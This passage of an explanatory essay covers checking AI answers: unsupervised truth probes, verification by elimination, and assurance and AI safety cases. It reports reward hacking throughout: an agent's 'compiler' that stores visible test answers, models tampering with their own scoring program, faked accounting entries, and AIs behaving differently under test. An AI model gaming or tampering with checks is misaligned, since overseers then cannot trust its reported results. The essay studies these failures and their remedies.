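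2. Run the model on both and record its *activations*, the numbers it calculates internally while processing text.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No", so that the last word no longer stands out.
4. Train a *probe*, a small program that converts activations into probabilities, to give each pair two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that make (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)² as small as possible.

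The first term is zero when the probabilities of the two statements add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that assigns 50% to every statement, which would otherwise pass. Probabilities of 90% and 10% give a penalty of 0.01, while 50% and 50% give 0.25.

A probe that tracks truth passes this check, but so do many other probes. One that is always wrong does as well as one that is always right, since 10% and 90% also score 0.01. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the same condition. For example, a probe could call the "Yes" statement true whenever the question has an even number of words, and the "No" statement true otherwise. One statement in each pair gets 100% and the other gets 0%, so the probe gets a perfect score of zero without using the meaning of the question.

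The probe can only use features that the activations contain, and Farquhar and colleagues found that such methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent. They also suggested that the consistency condition may not matter much, because standard methods could achieve much of the same result once the statements were paired. Similarly, in the forecasting experiment, corrections made a model's answers more consistent but not reliably more accurate.

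Later work has mostly supported the criticism. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge, and tries to remove distracting features. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) notes that any two-valued property should be consistent in this way, and finds that the search doesn't work reliably on every dataset.

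*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a different method that also needs no correct answers. It reached 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Contrast-consistent search reached 63.0%, even though the researchers reported its best result across different parts of the model. But the newer method fails on concepts that aren't prominent in the model.

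*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several such methods on labeling political statements as factually correct or incorrect. All but one produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to keep some checks out of training and use them only to reject finished models. This can be expensive. In the Alignment Forum example, only 18% of models pass, so developers would have to train five or six on average to get one that does. Adding an equally good test with independent errors would raise the share of passing models with the intended goals from 50% to 90%, but developers would then have to train about 11 models to get one that passes both tests. Testing also can't produce a good model if none of the developers' methods works.

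A reply to that post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some checks are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for testing. If developers leave a check out of training, they can still use it to measure the result, but the model can't learn from it. A held-back check can also become less reliable if developers keep adjusting their methods until a model passes.

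*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) shows that hidden tests can reveal failures that visible tests miss. The researchers gave coding agents 30 large tasks, such as building a database, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined them. Nearly all the agents' programs did very well on the visible tests. On tasks of over 25,000 lines of code, the largest gap between the visible and hidden scores was 100 percentage points. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the visible tests.

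Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as evidence of gaming, which is probably too strong. Combining features is harder than building them separately, so a program can fail the hidden tests through an honest mistake. Hidden tests are also not always the best way to detect gaming. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that an AI judge was very good at detecting clear cases and that hidden tests added little.

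Random checks help by lowering a trick's average reward. If the trick in the first example worked only half the time, it would earn less reward than genuine attempts, and its share would fall from 5% to under 1% in ten rounds. Egashira and colleagues found a similar effect when they made the "python" flaw apply only half the time. The model no longer exploited the flaw and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. An overseer could get this effect by choosing at random between checkers with different flaws. But if genuine attempts succeeded only 30% of the time, a trick that worked half the time would still spread. Random selection also lacks the guarantee of Freivalds' test unless each wrong answer has a known chance of being caught.

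To renew the checks, developers have to find flaws before the model learns to exploit them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests checkers for wrong passes before training begins, but a checker that passes no wrong answers in the generated cases may still pass others. Gupta and Joshi describe retraining AI judges on the tricks that had fooled them. This cut the average number of wrong passes during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight earlier collapses. A new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time, so developers would have to keep repeating the process.

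Developers can also occasionally use a reliable check that takes more resources to run. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker in one training step out of ten largely repaired the damage from the "Certainly" flaw. For the "python" flaw, they had to use it in every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trick alongside correct work, so the flawed checker's q still rose to 100%. Although the answers were good, passing the flawed check was no longer evidence of their quality.

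These remedies don't help if the model can change the check. Gupta and Joshi report that a small model with access to the program that scored it learned to tamper with that program in 99.9% of its attempts, while its true success rate was 1.2%. Checks should therefore run where the model can't edit them and use records it can't alter.

Even a record the AI can't alter may not be enough if the comparison is too coarse. The models in AccountingBench couldn't change the bank's balance, but they could change the entries that had to add up to it, and many false sets of entries give the right total. Matching each entry to a different line of the bank's own statement would expose both a payment recorded twice and an unrelated transaction added to hide it. This takes more work and would still miss a real payment recorded as the wrong kind of expense. To catch that, someone has to compare the entry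 with the invoice, which is also difficult for AI models. In one of Tumpati and colleagues' tests, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents.

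## Can ruling out errors ever show that an answer is right?

If an overseer could add enough checks to exclude every wrong answer, any answer that passed would have to be right. This is sometimes possible in arithmetic. In accounting, comparing every entry with its invoice and the bank's records would leave few ways for the books to be wrong.

### Four checks that settle a product

Casting out nines accepts 5482 as the product of 127 and 46, although the correct answer is 5842. Comparing remainders after division by 7 exposes the mistake. Since 127 leaves a remainder of 1 and 46 leaves 4, the product must leave 1 × 4 = 4, but 5482 leaves 1. The table shows the remainders for four divisors.

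| Divisor | 127 | 46 | Product must leave | 5842 | 5482 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 6 | 2 | 1 (from 12) | 1 | 4 |
| 13 | 10 | 7 | 5 (from 70) | 5 | 9 |

Only one whole number from 0 to 9,008 passes all four checks. Any two numbers that pass leave the same remainders on division by 7, 9, 11 and 13, so their difference is a multiple of all four divisors. No two of these divisors share a factor greater than 1, so the difference must be a multiple of 7 × 9 × 11 × 13 = 9,009. Two different numbers in the range are always less than 9,009 apart, so they can't both pass. The product of 127 and 46 is in the range because it is less than 130 × 50 = 6,500, so an answer in the range that passes all four checks is correct.

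Of the 9,009 numbers in the range, 1,001 pass the check by nines. Adding the check by sevens leaves 143, adding elevens leaves 13, and adding thirteens leaves one. An overseer who stopped after three checks could still accept 5,149.

The method works only if the range of possible answers is limited. Otherwise, 14,851 would also pass, since it is 5,842 + 9,009. The checks must also be independent. Dividing by 3 instead of 7 would add nothing, because a number's remainder when divided by 9 already determines its remainder when divided by 3. Seven numbers in the range would then pass, including 4,555.

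A complete set of checks amounts to verification. The checks contain enough information to produce the answer, since an overseer who had never seen a proposed answer could find 5842 by searching for the number with remainders 4, 1, 1 and 5. They also take more computation as answers get longer, because the product of the divisors must exceed the largest possible answer. For answers of up to 20 digits, these four checks would leave more than 10¹⁶ candidates. Freivalds' test takes so little computation because it allows a tiny chance of error.

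### From Bacon to Sherlock Holmes

*Eliminative induction* applies the same method to questions about the world. The investigator lists the possible answers, rules out all but one and accepts the one that remains. The English philosopher Francis Bacon proposed it in 1620. To find out what heat is, he compared hot things with similar things that were not hot. He ruled out light, for example, because moonlight doesn't feel warm, and he concluded that heat is a kind of motion. In 1843 John Stuart Mill described a stricter version, the *method of difference*. If two situations have different outcomes and differ in only one other respect, that respect must be responsible.

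The philosopher Alexander Bird, in *Eliminative Abduction*, illustrates this with the work of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the Vienna General Hospital. From 1841 to 1846, 9.92% of the women in one maternity ward died, mostly of childbed fever, compared with 3.88% in another. Medical students worked in the first ward and midwives in the second. Semmelweis excluded one explanation after another:

- Overcrowding and the climate affected both wards, so they couldn't explain the difference.
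- A priest on his way to dying patients might have frightened the women, but deaths didn't fall when he took another route.
- Women in the first ward gave birth on their backs, but deaths didn't fall when they lay on their sides.

Then a colleague died with similar symptoms after being wounded during an autopsy. This drew Semmelweis's attention to the students, who came to the ward from dissecting corpses. He made them wash their hands in chlorinated water, and from 1847 to 1858 the death rates were 3.57% and 3.05%.

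Bird calls reasoning by elimination *Holmesian inference*, after Sherlock Holmes's rule that once you eliminate the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth, "however improbable". Its three premises are that the fact has an explanation, that the hypotheses considered include every one that could explain it, and that the evidence has refuted all but one of them. If these premises are true, it follows logically that the remaining hypothesis is true. The Duhem–Quine problem casts doubt on whether evidence can refute a single hypothesis, but Bird thinks this worry is exaggerated.

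He accepts that the early eliminations didn't prove Semmelweis right, because doctors had proposed many other causes. The hand-washing did prove that something on the students' hands caused the extra deaths, because it changed one thing and the difference in deaths between the wards almost disappeared. But Semmelweis insisted that decaying matter caused every case of childbed fever, whether it came from corpses or from inside the woman's own body. His evidence had ruled out the alternatives to the narrower claim but not to this broader one, which was false.

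### Does surviving a test make a theory more probable?

The philosopher Karl Popper agreed that scientists should try to refute their theories, but he denied that surviving such attempts makes a theory probable. A law of nature covers an unlimited number of cases, and scientists can test only a few of them, so Popper argued that its probability is zero. If p = 0 in the odds formula for a passed check, the odds are zero, and no number of passes can raise them. Popper called a theory that had survived severe tests "corroborated", by which he meant that it had done well in past tests, with no implication about how it would do in future ones.

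Later defenders of elimination reject the starting probability of zero. Woodward (2025) writes in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry* that John Earman showed in 1992 how elimination fits into Bayesian reasoning. Each hypothesis on the list starts with some probability. When evidence excludes one, its probability passes to the others, since the total must stay at 100%.

This calculation also shows what happens if the list is incomplete. Suppose an overseer gives three explanations probabilities of 60%, 25% and 10%, and leaves 5% for anything not on the list. Tests then exclude the two likeliest. If the third explanation and the unlisted ones fit the results equally well, the third's probability rises to 10/(10 + 5), or 67%. If it had started at 1%, with the unlisted ones still at 5%, it would rise only to 1/(1 + 5), or 17%. Holmes's "however improbable" is therefore safe only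 when the list is complete. The less likely the remaining explanation was at the start, the more the overseer should suspect that the right one is not on the list.

### The answer nobody thought of

In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill warned that besides two rival hypotheses there are "probably a thousand more" that our minds are unfitted to conceive. Duhem likewise argued that even if Foucault's experiment had refuted the theory that light consists of particles, it would not have proved that light consists of waves, because light might be something else. Physicists now describe light with quantum theory, which neither side in that dispute had considered.

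In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford developed this worry into a historical argument, known as the *problem of unconceived alternatives*. Scientists have repeatedly ruled out every rival theory they could think of and accepted the one that remained. Later scientists adopted a theory that nobody had considered, even though the earlier evidence supported it equally well. Stanford concludes that today's fundamental theories probably have such rivals too. He accepts that elimination usually works for everyday questions, where people can think of the relevant possibilities. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* objects that it is unclear where the problem applies.

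The answer left after elimination can be correct even when other possibilities have not been ruled out. In the early 1980s, people with haemophilia developed AIDS, which ruled out explanations based on drug use or sexual behaviour. Bird points out that the clotting agent they received had passed through a filter that removes bacteria, so a virus seemed to be the only remaining cause. But prions, which are infectious proteins, can also pass through such a filter. Research on them was just beginning, and AIDS researchers would not have considered them. Ruling out the other causes made a virus likely enough to be worth looking for. Luc Montagnier's isolation of the virus in 1983, and later tests of its link to the disease, established the cause.

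### When a list can be complete

Woodward replies that scientists don't have to wait for alternatives to occur to them. Physicists have described a wide range of possible theories of gravity using a small set of measurable quantities. A single test can then exclude a whole class of theories, including ones that nobody has written down. For example, evidence that all objects fall the same way whatever they are made of counts against every theory that implies otherwise.

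Randomised experiments also let researchers rule out errors without listing them. If patients who choose a drug recover more often, the reason may be that they were younger, richer or healthier to begin with, and the list of such explanations has no obvious end. If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, none of these traits can influence the choice, so the researcher can exclude all these explanations as unlikely. The experiment can still mislead in other ways, for instance if many patients drop out.

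Another reply is to claim only that an answer is right within a limited range of conditions. Newton's law of gravity is a good approximation for slow objects in weak gravity, and Einstein's theory didn't change that. Smeenk (2026) argues in *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* that elimination identifies the best theory only within such a range, and that different fundamental theories may give similar results there. Tests under other conditions can distinguish these theories, but only if a theory connects the two sets of conditions. An overseer who has checked an AI's formula at low temperatures can accept it for low temperatures without accepting it for high ones.

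Bird replies that a list only needs to include explanations that could easily have been true. This may be a good account of knowledge, but it doesn't tell an overseer which explanations can safely be left out. McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, contends that no advocate of elimination has given a compelling justification for the list. He proposes to justify it with evidence about the research process. For example, a long and serious search that found no alternatives would be some evidence that few exist. This is weaker than the proof for remainders, because the searchers may all have overlooked the same alternatives.

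For an overseer of AI, a multiple-choice question is the easiest case. If exactly one of four options is correct, ruling out three shows that the fourth is right. Language models in Demir's experiment kept choosing a court holding after he had removed the right one, which shows why that condition matters. An open question, such as why a company's sales fell, has no list of possible answers, so an AI that suggests four causes and refutes three has not shown that the fourth is right.

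### Removing doubts about a machine

Safety engineers face this kind of open question whenever they ask what could go wrong. They often present their answer as an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is safe or has some other desired property. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed building such arguments by listing reasons for doubt and removing them, a method now called *eliminative argumentation*.

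Their example is the claim that nobody will misread the markings on the keys of a medical device's keypad. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity, and logs from trials show no user errors. Each piece of evidence raises doubts of its own.

| Evidence | Reason for doubt | Removed? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | The experts reviewed an outdated design | Yes |
| Expert review | The review process was poor | Yes |
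| Trial logs | The logs are inaccurate | Yes |
| Trial logs | There were too few trials | Yes |
| Trial logs | The users were not typical | No |
| Trial logs | The conditions of use were not typical | No |

When four of six doubts have been removed, Goodenough and colleagues write the confidence as 4|6, read as "four out of six". They stress that this is not a fraction and has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true. Splitting one of the removed doubts into three would change 4|6 to 6|8 without any new evidence. The count also gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. Goodenough and colleagues are more interested in the remaining doubts, which engineers can use to decide where to work next. They also acknowledge that people can always raise further doubts, so the engineers have to decide when to stop.

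Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, prefer to argue directly that a system is safe and to use doubts to challenge that argument. They express confidence as a subjective probability and, by default, add up the doubts about each part. If an engineer sees a 1% chance of a problem with each of four parts and a 10% chance with each of two others, the total doubt is 24%, which leaves 76% confidence. Unlike the count, this sum gives serious doubts more weight, but it depends on the engineer's judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues use such figures to direct effort, not to decide whether to accept a case.

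They also give a simple example of an incomplete list of errors. An electrician installs a light and confirms that the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. These checks miss the possibility that the bulb may burn out next week. The three checks were sound, but "working" should have included working for some time to come.

One benefit of the method is psychological. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company asks engineers to argue that their own system is unsafe. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they are arguing, so this instruction leads them to look for faults. By contrast, the participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiments took a lack of contrary evidence as support for GPT-4's answer.

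### Open doubts in AI safety cases

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to the most advanced AI models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim as unsupported while any doubt about it is unresolved. Every claim that depends on it is then unsupported too, up to the main claim that the system is safe. The safety team must refute the doubt, change the system or the argument, or explicitly accept the doubt as a remaining risk. Because safety teams have little time, the paper also proposes a way to prioritize doubts.

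*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case with a table of doubts, several of them still open. One is that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond, even if it hides nothing. The paper treats an open doubt as a sign that the case needs more evidence or argument, not that it will fail. Under the 2025 paper's rule, however, the main claim would remain unsupported until someone resolved or explicitly accepted these doubts.

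Another entry in the table is that an AI might use strategies with no human counterpart, so comparing it with human experts could understate the risk. This is a practical case of the problem of unconceived alternatives, because a more capable system may find a danger that the people writing the list could not have thought of. The safety case therefore relies heavily on safeguards that limit what the AI can do, and less on arguments that it is incapable of causing harm. Cutting off a system's internet access, for example, can block many attacks that nobody has listed, much as assigning patients to treatments by coin flip rules out unlisted explanations in a drug trial.

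According to the table, the main claim's numerical target of 1 in 10,000 also has no derivation and no assessment of confidence. Removing doubts one by one cannot produce such a number. In ordinary reliability testing, engineers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000. The trials must also resemble real use, and whether they did was the doubt that remained about the keypad. That doubt is harder to remove for an AI that can recognise a test and behave differently during it.
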